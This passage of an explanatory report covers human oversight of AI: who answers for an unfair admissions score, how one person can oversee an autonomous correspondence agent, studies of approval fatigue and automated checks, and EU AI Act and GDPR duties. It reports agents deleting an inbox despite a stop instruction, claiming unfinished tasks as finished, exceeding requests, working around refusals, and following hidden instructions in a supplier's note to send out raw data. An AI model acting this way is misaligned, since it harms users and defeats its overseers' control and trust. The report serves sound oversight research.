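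The formula also fails if responsibility means answerability. A well-intentioned reviewer can be answerable for an unfair score that she had no means of recognising, but she would not be an effective overseer. Baum and Langer co-wrote the 2024 paper and were also among those who adopted strict answerability in 2026. The two accounts are compatible if we use the 2024 definition to help establish whether someone was in a position to prevent a harm, and strict answerability to help establish who should explain it.

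Kiener's account does not fit overseers perfectly, because an overseer usually fails by not intervening, and Kiener sets aside the question of when people are responsible for omissions. If failing to correct a score counts as contributing to the rejection, the reviewer owes the applicant an answer. But her failure is harder to count as a contribution if her override did not work, because her inaction then made no difference.

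There is also a danger of creating new crumple zones, because a faultless reviewer who has to explain herself to an angry applicant may look guilty, even though philosophers distinguish answering for a decision from taking the blame for it. Baum and colleagues make this distinction more precise. A person offers a *justification* by showing that she did nothing wrong, and an *excuse* by admitting that something was wrong but showing that it would be unfair to blame her for it. She remains open to blame only if she can offer neither.

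### Who answers for an unfair rejection?

Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer and a deployer are both responsible for the same harm if each had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to the risk. Kiener adds that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death. So the university can't reduce its own responsibility by appointing a reviewer.

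To see where the accounts differ, suppose faulty software unfairly rejects a university applicant. The software company tested its product carefully and could not have foreseen the fault. University managers limited reviewers to fifteen seconds per file to save money, though they knew this was too little time to check a score. The reviewer did her best but missed the fault.

| Account | Reviewer (overseer) | University managers (deployer) | Software company (provider) |
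|---|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues' definition | Not responsible, because she couldn't tell | Responsible for the risk they knew about | Not responsible, because it couldn't foresee the fault |
| The same definition, with blame traced back | Responsible only if she caused her own ignorance, for example by skipping training | Responsible for setting the limit | Responsible only if it had knowingly neglected its tests |
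| Moral crumple zone (a warning about public reactions) | Gets most of the blame | Get too little | Gets too little |
| Meaningful human control | Can't provide it alone | Should put someone in place who understands the software | Should build software that responds to the right reasons |
| Strict answerability | Owes an answer if her inaction counts as contributing, but has an excuse | Owe an answer, and deserve blame unless they can justify or excuse the limit | Owes an answer, but has an excuse |

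None of these accounts makes the reviewer the main person at fault, though Elish warns that the public might. They disagree most about the software company. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the company can say that it wasn't responsible for a fault it couldn't foresee, but under Kiener's it still has to explain to the applicant what it did to prevent such faults. Baum and colleagues also say that a provider should supply a system that people can oversee and that a deployer should assign a competent overseer.

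Under strict answerability, too many people owe an answer. Engineers, testers, managers and the reviewer may all have contributed to the rejection. The applicant can't realistically question them all, and Kiener thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone to take responsibility. Kiener argues that this gives others permission to hold that person answerable, so nobody has to be singled out unfairly. Kiener (2025) develops this idea in a book on moral responsibility and AI.

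At the university, whoever set the fifteen-second limit should probably be the one to answer to the applicant. A manager can explain why the limit exists and change it before the next season, while the reviewer can only say that she didn't have enough time.

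## Can one person oversee AI agents that take many actions on their own?

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions with little human input. An admissions score stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, but an agent may have moved on to other actions long before anyone checks what it did. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages a university research leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining unimportant requests and passing on anything that needs the leader's attention.

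Marta could approve every action. If the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours and she spends 39 seconds on each, the typical time in one experiment described below, she needs almost three and a half hours a day, enough time to answer much of the mail herself.

Marta could instead read a summary every Friday. Baum and colleagues describe what the agent might do between summaries. It declines many meetings, each for a good reason, but it turns away a disproportionate number of students because they tend to ask at short notice, after collaborators and journalists have taken the slots. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen researchers who each had some reason to want it. The summary may show both patterns, but by then the students have gone without supervision and Marta can't take the manuscript back.

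### What people do when an agent asks permission

Most of the available figures come from programming, where agents write code and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans.

The 97% doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention, because most of the commands are probably harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

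The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked through them quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing individual approvals with an automated check by default. But the result is still far more informative than an approval rate, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

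The automated check blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%.

Experienced users tend to stop approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (uninterrupted stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving to monitoring. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't show how often an interruption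 prevented harm, or how often someone should have interrupted and didn't.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the company, found a similar rate in almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to make public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that its code had failed. These early adopters were clearly reading at least some of the results. But code that doesn't run is easier to notice than code that runs and is unsafe. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, the code that users kept introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves.

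*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. These figures don't measure how often such harm happens, because people don't file reports when things go well.

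Users may also lack a good way to stop the agent. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 of 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that ran autonomously had none. Users of five of the 30 couldn't easily step in until the agent had finished.

### When every step looks harmless

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the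 raw data.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each of four groups saw a different amount of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
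| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version explicitly told the reviewer the connection, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and it had no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. More information seems to help, but people took about twice as long to decide and still approved roughly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Marta has time to review a few important actions this way, but not 320 a day.

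### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person does much of the work before and after the agent acts. They take the idea partly from Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring becomes harder as a machine does more by itself, so the supervisor has to rely more on the planning, teaching and learning. For Marta, it would work like this:

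1. She writes what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It sets out the agent's purposes (keep her correspondence moving), its limits (never share unpublished work outside the group), the considerations it should weigh (students depend on her for supervision) and the conditions for escalation (ask her if a message mentions a complaint).
2. The agent acts within the agenda. It doesn't ask for approval unless one of the escalation conditions applies.
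3. She inspects the record, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes.
4. She revises the agenda, and the agent starts again under the new version.

The considerations are needed because a list of fixed rules would soon fail to cover a case. For example, Marta normally declines requests from journalists she doesn't know, but she would make an exception for an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. A human assistant would learn such priorities from colleagues and conversation. Baum and colleagues don't think we can count on an agent to do that, so Marta has to write them down.

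Some of the agenda comes with her job. She has duties to the students she supervises, and she must follow the university's confidentiality policy. But she may not realise how much she cares about something until the agent gets it wrong. Suppose that in its first week it declines 12 of 20 meeting requests from students (60%) and 18 of 80 from everyone else (22.5%). No single refusal looked wrong, but she plainly doesn't want students to be turned away more often than other people. She adds to the agenda that supervision comes before routine meetings, and that the agent must ask her before declining a third student in any week. If the same tendency returns, she will hear about it after two students have missed a meeting rather than twelve.

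This helps with the problem of reviewing too late only when she has already discovered the pattern, so the first twelve students still lost their meetings.

### Rules that settle nothing

When people write rules for an agent, the rules may not restrict it much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action.

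The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. They felt about as much in control as the other groups.

The simulation put nobody's money or privacy at risk, and most people wouldn't choose "never" for a rule so broad that it covers all spending. Participants also couldn't inspect what happened and revise their rules, so Yan tested only the first step of anticipatory oversight. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in escalation conditions, which is that each one sends a decision back to a person who may click "approve" without much thought. Marta should therefore use them sparingly and set a firm limit wherever she already knows her answer.

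*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a research platform whose agents can, by default, edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without this restriction, an agent could change the settings that determine what it needs permission for.

### What the agent's software has to make possible

Writing a good agenda achieves little if the software can't use it. Baum and colleagues make three demands on the system:

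- *Articulability* means that Marta can express her reasons along with their exceptions and relative importance, without having to flatten them into a list of rules.
- *Inspectability* means that she can compare what the agent did with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. A million machine-written justifications would fail this test because she could never read them.
- *Modifiability* means that she can change one consideration and have the change reliably reach the agent before she next inspects its work. A system that needed months of retraining for each revision would fail.

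They also describe four ways in which the process can break down. The examples here are about Marta's agent:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something important | Marta never mentions her students | Marta |
| Translation | The system can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | Her confidentiality policy becomes a filter for the word "unpublished" | The provider |
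| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda | It forwards the manuscript despite a clear limit | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | Marta skips the record, or can't make sense of it | Marta if she skipped it, the provider if it was unreadable |

The last column is about answerability in the sense of the previous section, which doesn't imply fault.

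Agents already fail to follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction set the right condition for escalation, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. Baum and colleagues also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so Marta needs a record of what the agent did that doesn't depend on its own account.

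Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent does and tracks which files it used to make others. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they also used it to block actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Software like this could enforce some of Marta's limits, although it would be less useful for vague considerations such as protecting the group's reputation.

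### The four conditions before, during and after

An overseer still needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but what these require changes from one phase to the next:

| | Writing the agenda | While the agent acts | Inspecting and revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Limits that the system enforces | A stop control that works, and the final say on escalated actions | Revisions that reach the agent |
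| Epistemic access | Knowing her own commitments and how the agent will interpret them | Knowing what an escalated action would complete | Seeing patterns in a reliable record |
| Self-control | Time to think through awkward cases | Attention when a rare request arrives | Reading the record even after several dull weeks |
| Fitting intentions | Accepting limits that make the agent less convenient | Refusing a useful action that goes too far | Looking for faults in her own agenda |

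Marta's causal power moves from single actions to the rules that govern them. Baum and Laux describe this as a shift from asking whether a decision was acceptable to asking whether she has adequately constrained the decisions the agent can make. A one-sentence rule about unpublished work can prevent hundreds of disclosures, but it can also cause hundreds if she mistakenly lists a rival laboratory as part of her group.

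She also gives up power over anything her rules don't cover, unless the agent recognises the situation as unusual and asks her. The evidence that agents do this is mixed. Anthropic found that its programming agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask, even though their longest turns lasted almost an hour.

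Refusing an action may not be enough either. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also tend to look for another way to do the same thing after a refusal. If Marta refuses to let her agent email the manuscript, it might share a link instead, so she has to explain what she objects to as well as refuse the step.

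Epistemic access may be the hardest condition to meet. She no longer has to know what is in every email, but she has to predict which of her commitments will matter and how the agent will apply them. Most people find it easier to recognise a bad reply than to describe in advance everything that would make one bad. The inspection therefore matters a great deal, because without it she would have to get the agenda right the first time.

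### Spreading the work over several people

An organisation can also divide oversight among people who work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers. People in the *real-time layer* correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the *systemic layer*, people such as developers study results over days or weeks and change the system or the way others use it. In the *compliance layer*, people enforce laws and contracts. Someone who can't deal with a risk passes it to another layer. For example, a radiologist who keeps correcting the same error reports it to the developers.

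Suppose Marta's university gives similar agents to 200 researchers. Her assistant, Pavel, handles the messages her agent escalates. Quentin, a technician, monitors all 200 agents and can suspend them. Rosa, the data protection officer, can order changes to how they handle confidential work. Pavel notices the manuscript going out but can't suspend the agent, and Quentin doesn't know about the manuscript.

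Neither Pavel nor Quentin meets all four conditions alone, but like the researcher and the dean in the earlier admissions example, they can reduce the risk together if they talk to each other. Knowledge and power are fairly easy to divide between them. Self-control and fitting intentions are harder to divide, because Pavel has to stay alert enough to notice the problem and care enough to report it, and Quentin has to read the report and be willing to act. Even if Pavel is very conscientious, he can't make up for Quentin ignoring his messages. So a group seems to meet the conditions when someone can notice a risk and get the warning to someone who can reduce it, and everyone involved does their part.

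This also complicates the claim that an effective overseer is morally responsible. If Pavel's message to Quentin gets lost, Pavel lacks the power to stop the agent and Quentin lacks the knowledge, so neither is responsible for the disclosure under the 2024 definition. The university should make someone responsible for ensuring that Pavel's messages reach Quentin.

Adding people can make oversight worse. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. Suppose one person working alone notices 50% of problems. Two people who work independently and just as hard would notice 75% between them. But if each relies on the other and notices only 25%, together they notice about 44%, which is less than the one person working alone.

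Software can do part of the real-time checking, as Anthropic's automated check does. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and its success rate stayed the same however long the session was. No person is supervising at the moment it blocks a command, so the check itself isn't human oversight. But the people who choose what it blocks and study what it misses can still be overseers, and that may be a better use of their attention than approving commands one after another all day.

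### Is it only paperwork?

A university could produce an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions without anyone changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger of an illusion of control. They think their demands make it easier to detect, for example because a real agenda contains reasons and exceptions rather than just boxes to tick. But an organisation can fake reasons too, so a change in the agent's behaviour after a revision would be a more convincing sign of control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the related point that an agent whose requests people approve as a formality is more autonomous in practice than under its official policy.

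Inspection also takes time. Marta's agent takes 320 actions a day, or 1,600 in a working week, and checking each for 39 seconds would take about 17 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take just over an hour. If the agent mishandles 1% of its actions, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but she might not recognise a single case as part of a pattern. She would see the pattern faster in totals for each type of correspondent, provided that someone had thought to count students separately. Baum and colleagues accept that an unsupported person will fail at this even with well-designed software, and say that employers have to treat the time for inspection as a requirement of the job.

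A more serious limit is that their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover several people who share the decisions, an institution in Marta's place, or agents that negotiate with each other. Much high-risk AI belongs to universities, hospitals and companies, where several people share the work. The layers proposed by Gaube and colleagues suit these organisations better, but they don't settle whose priorities go into the agenda when, say, Rosa wants strict confidentiality and Marta wants quick replies.

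Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight, organisations should wait to deploy it until its software can meet the three demands. They think the evidence suggests that current systems don't yet meet these demands in any substantial sense.

This follows if anticipatory oversight is necessary, a claim supported more by argument than by experiments. Nobody has yet compared a group that writes, inspects and revises an agenda with one that only approves actions. But there is considerable evidence against relying on approval alone, and an organisation that can't show its overseers have something better has little basis for calling their oversight effective.

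Marta could use her agent for some tasks now and wait on others. The agent probably isn't high-risk in the legal sense, but she could apply the same reasoning to each thing it does. It could sort her mail and propose meeting times now, because she can easily undo its mistakes. It shouldn't decline students or send out manuscripts until she can set limits that the software enforces and read a record that shows whether they worked.

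## What does EU law require of oversight, and how can compliance be tested?

A European university that uses admissions software and the company that built it will both have legal duties concerning the person who oversees the software. Most of these duties are in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 14 mainly binds the provider (the company), Article 26 binds the deployer (the university), and neither places a duty on the overseer.

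### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

1. The provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers the intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, and it matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
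3. Oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as an override, or identify measures for the deployer to take, such as having a second reviewer, or do both.
4. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things, which range from understanding the system's limits to stopping it.
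5. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has an extra rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate there.

The last paragraph makes the two people gates in Baum and Laux's sense. The word "separately" matters because two people who rely on each other can miss more errors than someone working alone. But the possible exceptions include police work and border control, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

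### What the deployer has to do

The university's main duty is in Article 26(2). It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the university also has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
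- monitor the software and, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a serious enough risk, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend it
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the software.

A university that builds its own software has the provider's duties as well.

The duty to suspend could give an overseer more power than her job description does. A reviewer may have no authority to switch the software off, but the university may have to do so once she reports a serious fault. The rule on logs is less helpful, because if the university keeps logs only for the minimum period, it could have deleted February's records by September, before anyone can compare one season with the next.

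### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as admissions, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

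Older systems may remain exempt for longer. If a company first sells a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the December deadline, and neither the company nor its customers have to comply unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is none for private employers. Because companies often retrain their models, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on what counts as a significant change.

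The amendment moved machinery, including factory robots, out of the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so a robot will need a design that people can oversee. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, however, so the employer's duty to appoint a competent overseer will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

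The European Union also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) is stricter about overseers, who must have the competence their role requires.

### How the law matches the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues compared the five abilities in Article 14(4) with their own conditions, using the text that the European Parliament had approved in March 2024:

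| Point | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | Matching conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
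| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Causal power, self-control |

They add that the competence, training, authority and support in Article 26(2) require epistemic access and causal power.

The match with self-control is weaker than it appears in the table. Sterz and colleagues list no technical feature that affects self-control, and a stop button won't help a reviewer who is too tired to notice a problem. "Support" in Article 26(2) seems a better basis for self-control, because a court could read it to include breaks and a manageable number of files.

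The text contains almost no equivalent of fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law deals with what people do, not what they want. They mention two partial substitutes. The Act addresses automation bias, which can interfere with an overseer's intentions, and its heavy penalties encourage compliance. But the penalties apply to providers, deployers and other businesses. A fine may motivate a university to choose its reviewers carefully, but it does not directly threaten a reviewer who is competent, well trained and fully authorised but uses her override to keep out applicants of one nationality.

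A court might close this gap by relying on the word "effectively" in the first paragraph, since a reviewer who sabotages applicants doesn't minimise risk. However, that paragraph concerns the design of the software, and the software company doesn't hire the reviewers. Discrimination law would often be a more direct remedy.

### Problems with the wording

Some of the five points are much more specific than others. A stop button is a definite object, but "properly understand" could mean reading a leaflet or taking a month-long course. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection of items that seemed useful during the legislative process. That is fair, though some unevenness is probably unavoidable because a control is easier to specify than an adequate level of understanding. The unevenness becomes a problem if companies concentrate on the requirements they can easily prove they meet.

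The list mentions the system's output but not its input. An overseer who doesn't know that a blank means "this school gives no grades" can read the score and still not see why it is wrong. A court could reasonably hold that interpreting an output correctly requires knowing what went into it. Article 26 covers the quality of input data but not whether the overseer understands them.

Oddly, the list names only one psychological bias, automation bias. Overseers are also subject to others, such as confirmation bias and algorithm aversion, which leads people to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier write that they believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They searched the Act's history for the reason it names only this one, but found no explanation. The Commission's draft of April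 2021 already mentioned automation bias, and an opinion by the Parliament referred to experiments on it.

They suggest, as a possible justification, that lawmakers may prefer people to make their own mistakes rather than hand their decisions over to a machine. But this preference can lead to worse decisions. A provider worried about point (b) could design its screens to cast doubt on every score, and reviewers would then override more of the sound ones. In the Swedish job centres described earlier, caseworkers who more often overrode the software got worse results on average.

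### Can anyone enforce awareness?

Point (b) makes the provider responsible for automation bias, which occurs mostly at the deployer's workplace. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the university decides how many files a reviewer gets, how long she works and what training she receives, all of which can affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think Article 26(2) should also oblige deployers to deal with the causes they control.

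They also warn that providers may try to meet the duty with just a notice, such as a line on the login screen telling reviewers not to trust the scores too much. They think that isn't enough, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so the measures have to work. In the old vigilance experiments, urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, which is some reason to doubt that a notice would work.

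Suppose an applicant sues because a reviewer accepted a faulty AI score. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the reviewer may have examined the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating the reviewer's work as an experiment for one lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps. If the logs show that the reviewer accepted 300 scores in a row after four seconds each, an expert could say with some confidence that she wasn't checking them.

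Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, not only to automation bias. Companies would then have to keep up as the evidence changed. This seems sensible, but many of the research questions are unsettled, so companies would have to follow ongoing debates as well as established findings.

### Deciding and overseeing under the GDPR

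Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing of their data, without human involvement. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents.

Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a person on the loop, who is a switch and not a gate. An organisation can therefore satisfy one article and not the other:

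- At the first university, committee members read every file and treat the software's score as one piece of information among many. The decisions are probably not automated, but nobody is watching for faults in the software.
- At the second, the software rejects everyone below a certain score unless a well-trained reviewer steps in. She may be an excellent overseer. But the many rejections she never looks at could still be automated decisions.

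Requiring a person to sign off on a decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the final decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, depended decisively on the score. If it did, it doesn't matter that someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise.

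One analysis concludes that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even if the oversight complies with the AI Act. The EU's data protection authorities had suggested in 2021 that qualified oversight could help to secure the right, in Article 22 of the GDPR, not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, an office whose staff nearly always follow the software, as clerks did in Polish job centres, risks having its decisions treated as automated. A university whose committee uses a score would need evidence that the committee actually weighs it against other information, but outsiders can rarely establish that a person made the decision.

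### Standards that are still missing

The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn phrases like "properly understand" into something an engineer or manager can carry out. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission lists a standard it requested in the Official Journal, a provider that follows this "harmonised standard" can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

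In a 2025 paper on testing for compliance, Langer and colleagues listed two relevant projects as still in development: CEN and CENELEC's framework for trustworthy AI, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105 was then a committee draft, an early stage in which national experts comment on the text. In July 2026 the European Union still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even when ISO/IEC 42105 is complete, following it won't by itself create the legal presumption, which requires the standard to be listed in the Official Journal.

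Companies can also use a guideline on Article 14 written by AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI. The July amendment requires the Commission to produce guidelines that cover both Article 14 and Article 26.

Even once a standard is finished, judges will still have to decide whether a particular arrangement was effective, because the presumption that following the standard satisfies the law can be rebutted in court. Sterz and colleagues worry that Article 14(4) is too vague to show standards bodies which arrangements a court would accept, and they offer their four conditions as a guide for both standards bodies and courts. A judge using the conditions would at least know to ask about the reviewer's inputs, workload and motives, but the conditions set no threshold for any of these.

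### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance, with many possible combinations between them. An auditor with a checklist would ask questions like these:

- Has someone told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much?
- Has the overseer had adequate training in what the system can and can't do?
- Is there a stop button?

Auditing with a checklist is cheap, and two auditors should usually get the same answers. But the admissions office could pass on all three questions even if the committee works from a list that the software exported before the reviewer made her corrections. An auditor could add a question about the exported list, but only after thinking of that problem. Langer and colleagues point out that such a checklist has no natural end. It could also specify the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift.

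In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare different arrangements, for example by giving two groups of reviewers different explanations of the same scores. Such tests measure what the law is supposed to achieve. But they require people who know how to run them, and one study seldom settles a question.

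Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That saves money, but a bad oversight arrangement can still clearly pass the checklist. It might be better to choose the method separately for each condition of effective oversight. An auditor can test an override in ten minutes by changing a score and checking whether the change appears in the committee's copy. A checklist can't show whether a reviewer recognises an unfair score, so that question needs an experiment even when the checklist result is clear.

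### Writing the arrangement down

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, which lies somewhere between a checklist and an open-ended review. It has fields for the work the AI does, for the people and tools that oversee it, and for each step from monitoring to intervention. An organisation completes the oversight fields separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Here is part of what an admissions office might write:

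| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose applicants fairly |
| AI system | Scores each application; known to mishandle missing grades |
| Oversight goal | Find and correct unfair scores |
| Oversight personnel | One reviewer, who can replace a score but can't suspend the software |
| Oversight organisation | Fifteen seconds per file; reports to the dean |
| Monitoring | Every score below the cut-off, daily |
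| Intervention | Replace the score and notify the software company |

The main benefit is that contradictions appear on the same page, where the manager who fills in the rows may notice them. For example, nobody can reliably find unfair scores with only fifteen seconds per file.

The template also asks about the overseers' intentions, which Article 14 leaves out. But its example of an intention is complying with regulations, which almost any organisation would write. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it helped clarify who was responsible for what. They found that good answers required people with different kinds of expertise, including someone who does the work. They didn't test whether organisations that complete the template prevent more harm.

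### No agreed pass mark

Any compliance test needs a pass mark, but EU law doesn't set one. A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty scores may be effective enough for a scholarship that students can reapply for next month, but not for admission to the country's only medical school.

Fairness is harder still, because people may disagree about which scores are faulty. The provider in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example sets the minimum selection rate for a minority group at 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the software breaks the rule.

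But seven interviews can't be split equally, so the software would have broken the rule whatever it did, and four to three is as close as it could get. An overseer who reports this result as unfair follows the provider's standard exactly but shows worse judgement than one who ignores it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider's number doesn't bind the overseer. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

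The July amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain harmful biases and they meet strict safeguards. A university could now compare results across groups that it previously had no clear legal basis to record, though the amendment doesn't require this.

### A test with planted errors

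Suppose the university wants to know what share of faulty scores its reviewer catches. It expects about 80% and wants to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives the number of faulty scores she has to see:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.8 × 0.2 reflects how much the result would vary by chance. If 1% of ordinary scores are faulty, she would have to review about 24,600 of them to come across 246. More precision quickly becomes impractical:

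| Margin of error | Faulty scores needed | Ordinary scores needed if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 24,600 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 153,700 |

At two minutes each, 24,600 scores would take 820 hours. Someone else would also have to find every fault she missed, or the university couldn't calculate the share. Planting errors solves both problems, because the university knows where they are and can choose how many there are. The test could work like this:

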